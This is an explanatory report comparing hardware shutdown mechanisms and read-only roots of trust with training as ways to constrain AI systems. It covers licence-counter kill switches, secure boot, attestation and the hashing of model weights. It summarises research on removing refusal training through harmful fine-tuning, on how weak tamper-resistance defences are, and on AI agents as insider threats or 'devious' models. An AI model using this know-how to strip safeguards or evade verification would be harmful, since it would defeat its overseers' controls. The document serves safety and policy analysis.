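# Hardware Shutdown and Read-Only Roots of Trust Compared with Training as Constraints on AI Systems

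## What is being compared, and why do some people trust hardware more?

Developers limit what an AI model does mainly by training it on examples of good behaviour until it behaves that way without supervision. Limits can also be built into the machine that runs the model, such as a circuit that can stop the chip or a small read-only component that can check software before the machine loads it. Proposals of this kind go back at least to 2021. Some of their advocates trust hardware more than training because further training can erase what a model has learned but can't alter a circuit.

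Stopping is the easiest behaviour to compare. Suppose a company trains a chat model to stop when a user tells it to. When the user types "stop", the training makes a short acknowledgement a far more likely output than another page of work. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposed a chip with circuits that keep a counter, called the usage allowance, which starts at zero when the power comes on. A licence, meaning a signed message from an outside authority, raises the counter, and each operation lowers it by one. At zero, the circuits halt the logic they control, regardless of what the model was computing or what anyone had typed.

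The chat model's tendency to stop depends on its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Llama 3 70B has about 70 billion weights. It is one of Meta's open-weight models, so anyone can download, run and change them. To run such a model, a chip uses all these numbers in multiplications and additions that produce a probability for each possible next fragment of text.

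Training sets the weights by gradient descent. A training program runs the model on some examples and computes the loss $L$, a single number that is large when the output is far from the desired one. Calculus then gives, for each weight $w$, the slope $\partial L/\partial w$, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The program moves every weight a small step against its slope:

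$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The program repeats this many times with fresh examples. If enough of them pair the word "stop" with a reply that stops, the model usually stops. Training leaves the developer with a file of changed numbers, in which nobody has written a rule about stopping.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, using the same formula. The formula works for any examples a person supplies, so fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken the habit of stopping. A trained constraint is a limit that exists only because training gave the weights certain values. A hardware constraint is a limit that circuits or physical devices enforce regardless of the weights' values.

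Petrie's chip also depends on a stored number, the key it uses to tell real licences from forged ones, but training cannot change this number. Petrie puts the key in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents the factory fixes in the physical layout of the circuit. Mask ROM has no mechanism for writing, whereas programs routinely overwrite ordinary memory, which holds a model's weights while it runs. Petrie prefers mask ROM even to antifuses, tiny links that a manufacturer can set once after production, because somebody could set those wrongly, by accident or on purpose.

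The key belongs to a digital signature scheme. The authority generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it can show to anyone. It computes a signature from a message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and the check fails if even one bit of the message changes. Without the private key, nobody should be able to produce a signature that passes. Petrie points out that a thief who took the chip apart and read the public key would learn nothing useful, because that key isn't secret.

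A read-only root of trust also depends on a key that software cannot overwrite. A root of trust is the component a computer relies on without checking it, and all the computer's other checks start from it. It can check the signature on software or a file of weights before the machine loads it, and it need not be able to stop a chip.

### The layers under a deployed model

A model in use rests on several other layers, and different people control them.

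| Layer | What it does | Who can normally change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the model's output | The developer; for an open-weight model, anyone with a copy |
| Serving software | Loads the weights, passes requests in and answers out, applies filters | The company that hosts the model |
| Operating system | Gives programs their memory, files and network access | The machine's administrators |
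| Firmware | Starts the chip and manages it at a low level | Usually the chip maker, who writes and signs updates that the owner installs |
| Chip | Carries out the arithmetic | The designer, before manufacture; afterwards only someone who can tamper with it physically |
| Power supply | Keeps everything above it running | The data centre's operator, or anyone who can reach the cable |

The right-hand column lists people. That is accurate enough for a model that only answers questions, but many models now run as agents, programs in which a model takes actions on a computer. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026), who work on computer architecture at Princeton, point out that agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can execute commands, launch processes and modify files on the host machine. An agent with enough of those permissions belongs in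 the second and third rows next to the administrators. Ma and Forzani use the security term "insider threat" for such an agent because it already holds the permissions it would misuse.

Somebody can stop a model at most of these layers. In *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 briefing from a policy centre at Georgetown University, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji use the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control of the stop at a given layer. This may not be the technology's developer or owner. At the lowest layer, a crude stop already exists. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cut-off is probably trivial to make, because "you literally unplug a cable."

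Petrie argues for building a stop into the chip because people may not be able to reach the chip to unplug it. He grants that physical control of data centres is the most straightforward way to govern them. But companies and governments have commercial and strategic reasons to put powerful chips in places with little oversight, where thieves or smugglers may get hold of them. Nobody can reliably send an "off" command to a chip in an unknown location that its holder has shielded and disconnected from the internet. Petrie therefore proposes that the chip run only while it keeps receiving fresh permission, which engineers call a dead man's switch. Mark Nitzberg, who directs Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, described a version to Hall in which each data-centre chip must receive a message every minute or stop operating.

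### The argument in its simplest form

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can remove a constraint that training stored in them. It does not change the hardware's circuits, so it cannot remove a limit that a circuit enforces.

Suppose someone removes the trained constraint by fine-tuning the chat model from the opening example until it carries on after being told to stop. If they then run the altered model on Petrie's chip, the counter still falls by one with each operation, and the chip still halts at zero. This shows only that training the model doesn't remove the chip's limit. How useful that is depends on what the circuit limits and what else can go wrong with it.

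Advocates of hardware often make a looser version of the argument. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre writes that people can copy software at almost no cost, move it across borders and modify it instantly, and that none of this is true of hardware. His point covers all software, including the serving software and the operating system, and is mostly about how hard chips are to make and move. He adds that a regulator that licenses computation in small increments can turn off a running model by withholding the next licence.

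Ma and Forzani favor hardware for a different reason. They argue that training and filters on a model's inputs and outputs leave the model's capability intact, and that jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and deception by the model defeat them. They also object that access controls run in the same software as the agent they restrain. They want to enforce limits below any layer the model can reach. Their argument concerns what a running model might do to its surroundings, whereas the argument from fine-tuning concerns what a person might do to the model beforehand. Both arguments recommend the same layer, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

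### Who has argued for hardware, and against whom

The early proposals were sweeping. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021), a preprint about artificial superintelligence, described a switch that would reset all computing devices. A worldwide radio broadcast or an internet message could trigger the reset, as could a local dead man's switch that missed its regular "All-OK" signal. The adversary was the AI itself. The scheme would have needed a component in practically every device on earth, and later proposals targeted the much smaller set of specialised chips in data centres.

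They also aimed at different adversaries. In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips* by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. The report proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required one, its operating licence was current. The proposal was a response to smuggling, which was getting advanced chips to prohibited buyers despite American export controls. A smuggled chip is much less useful if somebody must keep renewing its licence. The report defines its adversary as anyone who tries to circumvent the mechanism, such as a company evading regulations. That definition does not cover a model that misbehaves on a properly licensed chip.

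The CNAS proposal builds largely on existing technology. According to its report, iPhones already use on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorised applications, and Google uses them to verify remotely that chips in its data centres are uncompromised. *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024) mentions a November 2023 demonstration in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and Mithril Security, a start-up, used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model. Such commercial features do not usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden them.

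Petrie's work belongs to the same line of research. His first version, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), put the licence check in firmware because he thought some existing chips could support it within a year. The 2025 design moved the check into thousands of separate circuits because a firmware check gives a skilled attacker a single point to defeat. Petrie mentions loss of control over AI among his reasons for wanting an off-switch, but he designs against people running a secret project with about a billion dollars who want to unlock more than 10,000 chips.

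Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, discussed AI safety in a keynote at the AI Infra Summit in Santa Clara in September 2025, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI hardware chief calls for kill switches to counter devious AI models*. The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing* gives the fullest account of the keynote, most of which dealt with memory, networking and power for agents that work in the background for days. On safety, Ho observed that most current work is in software and assumes that the hardware is secure, does the right thing and can be unplugged. He did not claim that anyone had lost the ability to unplug it, but he said that "the models are really devious" and that, as a hardware engineer, he wanted to be sure.

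According to The Next Platform, Ho proposed real-time kill switches in the orchestration fabric of AI clusters, sensors in the silicon to detect abnormal patterns of computation and memory use, and protected areas in processors to enforce alignment policies. These proposals are closer to broad ideas than to detailed designs. Software ordinarily handles orchestration, which assigns work to machines across a cluster, so a kill switch there might not strictly be a hardware constraint. Still, Ho is better placed than most advocates to build such controls. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) posted a talk in which he presented early results from Jalapeño, the company's first custom chip for running models.

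In Ma and Forzani's paper, which followed in July 2026, the attacker may be a frontier model running as an agent, a malicious person, or the two together. The person may even have physical access to the chip, but the scheme's security rests on the assumption that neither can alter the chip's circuits. Their mechanism slows the chip instead of halting it, since a full shutdown would also stop harmless work on the same hardware. They leave detecting misbehaviour to others.

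The difference in aims matters most when an honest customer runs a dangerous model. The customer has a valid licence, so a module of the kind CNAS describes lets the chip run. Ma and Forzani criticise chip licensing for treating the threat as unauthorised use, and say it fails when the model's aims diverge from the user's. As a partial remedy, Fist suggested to Knight that a regulator could permit a model's deployment only if it had scored above some threshold on a safety evaluation. The chip would then enforce a judgement about the model, but people would first have to make that judgement from tests.

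None of these proposals has become standard practice. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists hardware-enabled mechanisms as a subject that needs research and says the main barrier is the engineering challenge of implementing and integrating them. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, rejects any kill switch in its products in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, because it says kill switches would be a gift to hackers. In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. Hall described the bill in September 2026 as still in committee. A separate bill, the Chip Security Act, does deal with hardware, but it concerns the location of chips. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports that bill, quotes a clause stating that it may not be read as requiring a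 kill switch.

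## Why can further training undo trained behaviour?

Nothing in the formula for gradient descent protects what earlier examples taught, so new examples can undo it. One number is enough to show the effect. Suppose a model's whole tendency to refuse harmful requests came from a single refusal score $s$, and its probability of refusing was

$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

A score of 0 means the model refuses half the time, and a score of 4 means it refuses 98% of the time. Now someone fine-tunes it on a harmful request paired with a reply that complies. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the desired reply. Here that probability is $1 - \sigma(s)$, so the loss is $L = -\log(1 - \sigma(s))$, and its slope with respect to $s$ works out to exactly $\sigma(s)$. The update rule for weights then becomes

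$$s_{\text{new}} = s - \eta\,\sigma(s)$$

With $\eta = 1$, five steps bring refusal below 50%:

| Steps taken | Refusal score | Probability of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 98% |
| 1 | 3.02 | 95% |
| 2 | 2.06 | 89% |
| 3 | 1.18 | 76% |
| 4 | 0.41 | 60% |
| 5 | −0.19 | 45% |

The steps are largest when the model refuses most firmly, because its behaviour is then furthest from the example. Training the model to refuse more firmly therefore adds little protection. With a starting score of 8, which means 99.97% refusal, the refusal rate would fall below 50% after nine steps instead of five. The steps are small when the model already behaves like the example. If harmless requests had a separate score of −4, training on a helpful answer to one would move that score by less than 0.02.

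A single score is a crude model, but it may roughly fit how some models refuse. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) reports that Andy Arditi and colleagues found refusal in 13 open models depended largely on one direction in the models' internal activity. Suppressing that direction nearly ended refusals of harmful prompts. Other researchers have since found several such directions, and in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's own tests, Llama-3-8B's refusals hardly depended on the single direction after one kind of extra safety training.

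The example is much simpler than a real model, which uses the same billions of weights to produce refusals and everything else. Training on an unrelated task can therefore weaken refusal, and an attempt to remove refusals can damage other abilities. In the example, training on one request also changes the response to all the others, but a real model may instead learn an exception that covers only the training examples.

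Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on small sets of harmless examples. Another model then graded its answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). The average score was 1.01 before fine-tuning and 1.00 after training on 100 ordinary examples, which the model had little reason to refuse. Four other sets taught the same answers, but the model had initially refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of their requests. Training on these sets gave average scores of 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 respectively. As in the one-number example, training did more damage when it had to overturn more refusals.

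However, overturning refusals was not sufficient. The model initially refused 91% of one further set and 94% of another. After training on the first set, it failed to refuse 69% of harmful requests, compared with only 5% after training on the second. Wang and colleagues think the second set let the model learn a narrow exception instead of refusing less in general. They ran each condition only once, so the large gaps are more reliable than the small ones.

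### What fine-tuning does to real models

Most experiments measure refusal of harmful requests rather than stopping on command, but fine-tuning affects both behaviours in the same way. Whether trained models accept shutdown in the first place is a separate question.

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues at Princeton, Stanford, Virginia Tech and IBM overrode many of the safety features of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for $0.20 in fees. Peter Henderson, a member of the team, wrote in Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) that Meta's open-weight Llama-2-Chat lost its safeguards at similar cost and effort. The team also found that training on Alpaca, a popular collection of harmless instructions, could make the models less safe even when no one intended it.

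That second finding is less consistent across models. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, its harm score was only 1.13, compared with 4.64 after training on openly harmful data. Other harmless data has made models much more harmful. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained three chat models on three tasks in a row: completing computer code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additions to the weights. Before and after training, they gave each model 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, and a separate model judged whether it had complied.

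| Model | Harmful compliance before | Average after, over six task orders | Range across orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 33.5% | 19.6–52.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 68.7% | 57.9–76.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.1% | 8.5% | 5.8–15.4% |

No order brought any model back to where it started. The science questions raised Llama's rate to just 10.4% when they came first, but the final rate averaged 47.7% when they came last. Llama's refusal rate for harmless requests that merely sound dangerous also fell from 72.4% to 12.3%, which suggests that the training had weakened refusal in general.

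The effect of further training on trained behaviour depends on how the training is done as well as on its subject. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, report that dividing the loss differently among the parts of each example changed how far the safety guardrails eroded, at the same task accuracy.

Someone fine-tuning a model can usually preserve its refusals. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000 examples and also trained the model to stay close to its original outputs on the safety examples. Average harmful compliance ended below its starting point, at 1.1% for Llama and 7.4% for Mistral, and the models learned the tasks about equally well. However, Mistral refused 61.5% of the harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 13.0%. This method works only if the person doing the fine-tuning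 chooses to use it.

Many people who publish fine-tuned models do not apply it, or do not say whether they have. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) audited models from the public site Hugging Face, scoring each from 0 to 100 on how reliably it avoided harmful help. Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B averaged 4.9 points below Meta's chat version, while four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B averaged 0.7 points above their original. Individual fine-tuned models varied much more, scoring up to 18 points better or 14 points worse. Han and Takahashi call the result "not a uniform safety collapse". Even the Llama average probably overstates the harm, because one of the eight was the base model that Meta had not yet trained as an assistant. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points. The sample also includes models whose makers had deliberately weakened their refusals, so it can't show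 what ordinary users should expect.

### How much the measure matters

Some of this variation comes from how the loss is measured. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's fine-tuned Llama models went from 5.8% to 33.5% on HarmBench and from 1.2% to 12.8% on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. Both benchmarks show a loss, but the increase on HarmBench is more than twice as large in percentage points.

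Using a different benchmark can reverse the conclusion about whether fine-tuning made a model safer. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models for the Canadian AI Safety Institute in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. After training on school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another. Averaged over all 1,840 test questions, its proportion of harmful answers rose from 5.1% to 6.9%. Training on science questions lowered it to 3.6%, and the mathematics training lowered the proportion for Qwen3-4B from 27.0% to 8.5%.

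The model judging the answers can also be wrong. Training on multiple-choice questions appeared to raise Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful answers to 48.7%. But the model had learned to answer in single letters, even to dangerous questions, and Llama Guard, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues used as the judge, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Much of the apparent loss of safety was therefore a loss of ability. The researchers recommend checking whether a model's answers are coherent before drawing conclusions about its safety.

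Trained refusals are still vulnerable to a determined attacker, who needs only one successful fine-tuning run, even if the average run fails to remove them.

### When someone tries to remove the safeguards

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured what such an attacker could achieve. They tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Two kinds trained the model on harmless data, six trained it on harmful data, and the ninth altered its internal values as it ran without changing its weights. For each combination of model and tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth.

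The researchers rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that raised its score most. Mistral-7B's chat version rose from 0.64 to 0.90, and all the models of 7 to 8 billion weights without added defences ended between 0.86 and 0.90. The 21 models included base models, so a high score does not always mean that a model lost safety training, though for the chat models it mostly does.

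The condition about ability makes the result more convincing, because with it in place the tampered models kept most of their ability. Without it, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B had fallen from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test, and a model that weak might agree to anything and still be of little use to a criminal.

There was no evidence that larger models were safer. In a smaller trial, after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 scored 0.93 and the 8-billion version scored 0.83, where higher is less safe.

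### Training that is meant to resist removal

Tamper-resistant training is meant to prepare a model for this kind of attack. In one method, TAR, the training program simulates someone fine-tuning the model on harmful data, then adjusts the original weights to make the simulated attack less effective. This would be impossible in the one-number example, because the score can only go up or down. But in a model with billions of weights, a developer can hope to find settings from which an attacker's steps make little progress.

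So far the gains have been small. Hossain and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B released by TAR's developers. TAR lowered the worst harm score by 0.12, but the model scored about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves, the average score over all the malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on the same Llama model, and two other models showed no improvement. None of the six other defences they applied withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities.

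The defences worked better against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 training steps with 2% harmful data, and tuned a defence called Booster against that attack. Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harm score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, no version of the two defences they tuned this way kept any model's harm score below 0.82. Such a defence might protect against accidents or half-hearted attempts, but an attacker can train for longer.

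This helps to explain the wide gap between the resistance developers report and what other researchers find. Developers often report that their tamper-resistant models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. According to a 2025 review cited by Hossain and colleagues, the best result to hold up in other researchers' tests is several hundred steps. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) also puts the limit of earlier methods at several hundred steps or fewer. Stephen Casper led the review and is an author of both papers, so the two figures are not independent.

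O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge at all, rather than training them not to share it. A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict vast amounts of text. The team filtered out documents that seemed to bear on biological weapons, about 8% of the pretraining text in their stricter version, and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

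The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens (fragments of text). The models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it, as measured by biology questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia articles did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an alternative method that disrupts how a trained model internally processes a dangerous subject.

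### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

Fine-tuning a model to refuse typically leaves its underlying ability to answer in place. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Samyak Jain and others, which calls the thin layer that fine-tuning adds a "wrapper". A little more fine-tuning can bring the ability back into use, because the attacker only has to make answering more likely than refusing. This is one general change, so a few examples can be enough to teach it.

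An attacker has no such shortcut for restoring missing knowledge. An example that teaches the model one fact about a virus does not teach it the next, so the attacker has to find the relevant material and train the model on a great deal of it. In the one-number example, removing a refusal habit means lowering one score that many requests share, whereas restoring knowledge means setting a separate score for each of many facts. Comparing ten examples with 300 million tokens gives only a rough idea of the difference, because the first figure comes from a test of willingness to answer and the second from a test of correct answers, on different models.

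The protection has gaps. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied information. The models were also small and not meant to compete with the best of their size. A multiple-choice test of related facts is only indirect evidence of whether a model could help somebody make a weapon.

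Filtering also suits only some constraints. A developer can leave a subject out of the training data, but leaving out text can't teach a model to stop when told, which is a habit it has to learn in training. The claim that fine-tuning erases what a model has learned therefore has strong support for habits such as refusing and, by extension, stopping. It applies much less to knowledge that the model never had.

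### Who can fine-tune what

All these attacks require access that many users don't have. Fine-tuning requires either write access to the weights or a service that changes them for the customer.

| How people get the model | Who can change its weights | What the developer can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight download | Anyone with a copy and enough computing power | Build in resistance before release; nothing to copies already downloaded |
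| Hosted model with a fine-tuning service | The provider, using examples from the customer | Screen the examples, add safety examples, test the result, withdraw it |
| Fixed hosted model | The provider only | Retrain, replace or withdraw it |

The argument from fine-tuning applies most fully to open-weight models. Computing power is not much of an obstacle to attacking small ones. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step attacks took about 17 hours on two NVIDIA H200 chips. A developer who later finds a weakness can publish a better version but cannot recall the old one, and altered copies will run on any machine that does not check for changes.

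A fine-tuning service leaves the provider with more control. The provider can run the kind of mixed training that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested and refuse to serve a model that fails a safety test afterwards. Stanford HAI's article nevertheless argued that a closed model with such a service has risks closer to those of an open model. In 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo's fine-tuning service accepted the ten harmful examples, which supported that view.

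Screening for harmful content would probably catch an attempt that crude, but not every attempt. Wang and colleagues found that Llama Guard flagged none of 1,000 harmless examples that trained against refusals, yet training on them raised Llama-3.1-8B's harm score to 2.82. They argue that anyone vetting fine-tuning data should consider what behaviour it overturns as well as what it contains. A provider could do this by checking how often its model refuses a customer's examples before training on them. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, the provider also keeps the altered weights on its own machines and can stop serving them.

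Customers of a fixed hosted model can only send it prompts. They may find a prompt that gets round its training, but they cannot fine-tune the training away, so the risk of fine-tuning is no reason to prefer a circuit as protection against them. Only the provider's staff, and any intruder who gains the same access, could change the hosted model's weights. The provider may also weaken the trained behaviour by accident when it updates the model, because updates are further training. A thief who copies the weights can fine-tune the copy just as anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model.

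## What does a read-only root of trust verify about a model?

A read-only root of trust can help a computer verify that a model's weights match an approved version. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the computer can compare the weights file with a record of the approved version and refuse to load anything that doesn't match. But a program makes that comparison, and whoever controls the computer could replace it with one that accepts every file. To guard against this, the computer starts from read-only code that checks the next program before running it, and each program then checks the one after it. The weights would be checked last.

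### From power-on to the owner's software

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a security chip, and its *Secure Boot* describes how the Earl Grey version starts up. When the power comes on, the processor runs code from mask ROM, the kind of memory in which Petrie would store his licence key. Hardware settings prevent any other code from running at this point. The ROM code looks in rewritable memory for the next program, the ROM extension. The extension comes with a manifest, a block of data that holds the extension's signatures and identifies the public keys for checking them.

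Anyone can sign a program with their own key, so the ROM code checks that the manifest's key is among those the chip's maker stored in one-time-programmable memory at the factory. If it isn't, start-up fails. The ROM code then computes a hash of the extension, which is a number that is always 256 bits long, whatever the length of the data, and changes if any part of the data changes. The maker's signature is valid only for the hash of the genuine extension, so a modified one fails the check.

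Some chips store only a hash of the public key because it takes up less space. The full key then arrives with the software, and the chip accepts it if its hash matches the stored one. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that companies build into their own processors, allows this for the machine owner's key, according to the specification from its maintainer, CHIPS Alliance (2025).

If the signature is valid, the ROM code hands control to the extension, which checks the next program in the same way but with different keys.

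| Stage | Who can change it after manufacture | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| ROM code | Nobody | Nothing |
| ROM extension | The chip's maker, by signing an update | The ROM code, with the maker's keys |
| Bootloader | The chip's owner | The ROM extension, with the owner's keys |
| Operating system and later programs | The chip's owner | Whatever checks the owner has put in the bootloader |

If the extension fails its check, the ROM code tries a second stored copy. If that also fails, the chip does not start. Nobody can repair a mistake in the ROM code, so designers keep it short. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* sets the goal of a base ROM with no bugs, alongside a second ROM section that the maker can patch.

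OpenTitan guarantees only that no unauthorised code runs before the owner's code begins. A model loads much later, so whether anything checks its weights depends on the owner's software.

### A record that later software cannot erase

Secure boot blocks software without a valid signature. Many devices also keep a record of the software they ran, so that somebody else can judge it later. Before a component runs, the component already in control measures it, which means computing its hash. The device adds the result to a measurement register, a small piece of protected memory, by the rule

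$$\text{new} = H(\text{old} \,\|\, H(\text{component}))$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two numbers end to end. Suppose the register starts at zero and the device runs firmware $F$ and then an operating system $S$. The register holds first $r_1 = H(0 \,\|\, H(F))$ and then $r_2 = H(r_1 \,\|\, H(S))$. An outsider who knows the genuine $F$ and $S$ can work out $r_2$ and compare.

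If an attacker has replaced $S$ with a tampered version, the firmware measures that version before running it, so the register already holds a different value, $r_2'$, when the tampered system takes control. No operation writes a chosen value to the register. These registers "can only be 'extended'", according to a presentation on Caliptra at Hot Chips (2023), a conference for chip designers. To restore $r_2$, the tampered system would have to find a number $x$ for which $H(r_2' \,\|\, x) = r_2$. With a good 256-bit hash function, nobody knows a better method than guessing, and each guess has a chance of about 1 in $10^{77}$. Restarting the device clears the register, but the ROM code then starts measuring again from the beginning.

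The record includes only what was measured. Caliptra's ROM can store at most eight measurements before Caliptra's main firmware starts. If the surrounding chip has more than eight to store, CHIPS Alliance requires it to turn attestation off until the next full restart.

A related standard, DICE, works the measurements into the device's keys. Each OpenTitan chip has a secret root key that software can't read. At every stage, the hardware combines the last key with the next program's measurement to derive a new key. If the bootloader changes, the chip gets a different key and needs a different certificate, so the modified device can't pass as the old one. *Caliptra*, an article by the security software company wolfSSL, describes the result as a chain in which each layer's identity depends on everything that ran before it.

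### Reporting to an outsider

Attestation lets a remote verifier read this record. A user's post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes the exchange for the company's Hopper chips. The verifier generates a nonce, a random number used only once, and the chip returns signed measurements. The verifier then checks the chip's certificate, uses it to check the signature, and compares the measurements with reference values for genuine software.

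Without the nonce, the operator of a tampered machine could resend a report saved before the tampering, and its signature would still be valid. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists what the final result contains, has separate entries for whether the nonce matched and whether the measurements matched.

Attestation does not stop anything by itself. *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (Rajwade, 2026), an article by a Google Cloud architect, describes software that requests a report before assigning work to a cluster and cancels the job if anything differs from what is expected. An operator who controls that software can remove this step. An outside party has more leverage if it holds something the machine needs, such as a key to decrypt the weights, and releases it only after receiving a matching report.

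### Adding the weights to the chain

To bring a model into the chain, the owner's checked software would start a checked loading program. That program would hash the model's weight file and compare the result with the hash in a signed manifest.

A toy hash function shows what happens when one weight changes. The function starts from zero. For each weight in turn, it multiplies the running total by 31, adds the weight, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 10,007. The approved model's weights are 12, 5, 9 and 4, and someone has changed the 9 to an 8.

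| After weight | Approved file | Altered file |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 377 | 377 |
| Third | 1,689 | 1,688 |
| Fourth | 2,328 | 2,297 |

The manifest lists 2,328. The loading program computes 2,297 from the altered file and refuses to load it.

A forger could defeat this function by also raising the last weight from 4 to 35, which brings the total back to 2,328. Cryptographers designed real hash functions such as SHA-256 to prevent this kind of repair. Changing one bit of a file scrambles the entire result, and nobody has published a practical way to make a second change that restores it. Such a check would therefore catch a fine-tuning run that altered one weight in 70 billion as surely as it would catch a different model. It would not show what the change did, because correcting a weakness and sabotaging the model both produce a mismatch.

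Model publishers already use signatures of this kind. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) announced a tool that signs models of any format and size (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). OpenSSF considers this important because the team that trains a model generally isn't the one that deploys it, so other people handle the file in between. NVIDIA signs its published models under the resulting standard. The manifest lists a hash for every file, and one signature covers the whole set, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the fragments a model reads. According to the security company HiddenLayer, Google's model-sharing site Kaggle is adopting the standard too.

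The tool is ordinary software, and the standard doesn't require a machine's operator to run it. A publisher's signature therefore protects a customer who wants the genuine model, but doesn't stop an operator from running an altered one. To stop the operator, the hardware has to enforce the check, and the operator must be unable to replace any program from the ROM code to the one that loads the model.

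### Why the check happens at loading

A model with 70 billion two-byte weights occupies 140 GB. Hashing it takes 70 seconds if the machine hashes 2 GB per second, an assumed but reasonable speed. An operator who starts a server and leaves it running for weeks will hardly notice the delay.

The check is too slow to repeat every time the model uses its weights. A model of this kind uses them for every token it produces, so with a full check before each token, a 500-token answer would take almost ten hours. Hourly checks would take up about 2% of the machine's time if work stopped during each one, but altered weights could run for most of an hour before anyone noticed. Eight chips that each hashed an eighth of the file would finish in about nine seconds, which is still far too slow to check every token.

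A hash tree avoids hashing the whole file at once. The publisher splits the file into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until a single root hash remains. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* permits this for software too large to load and hash whole, though it notes that the method adds an ongoing requirement. Split into 1 MB blocks, the 140 GB file has 140,000 blocks, and a machine can check any one of them against the root with about 18 further hashes. This makes it practical to check blocks as they arrive from the disk. The tree doesn't help much after the weights are loaded, because the chip reads them from its own memory repeatedly, and checking every read would bring back most of the hashing work.

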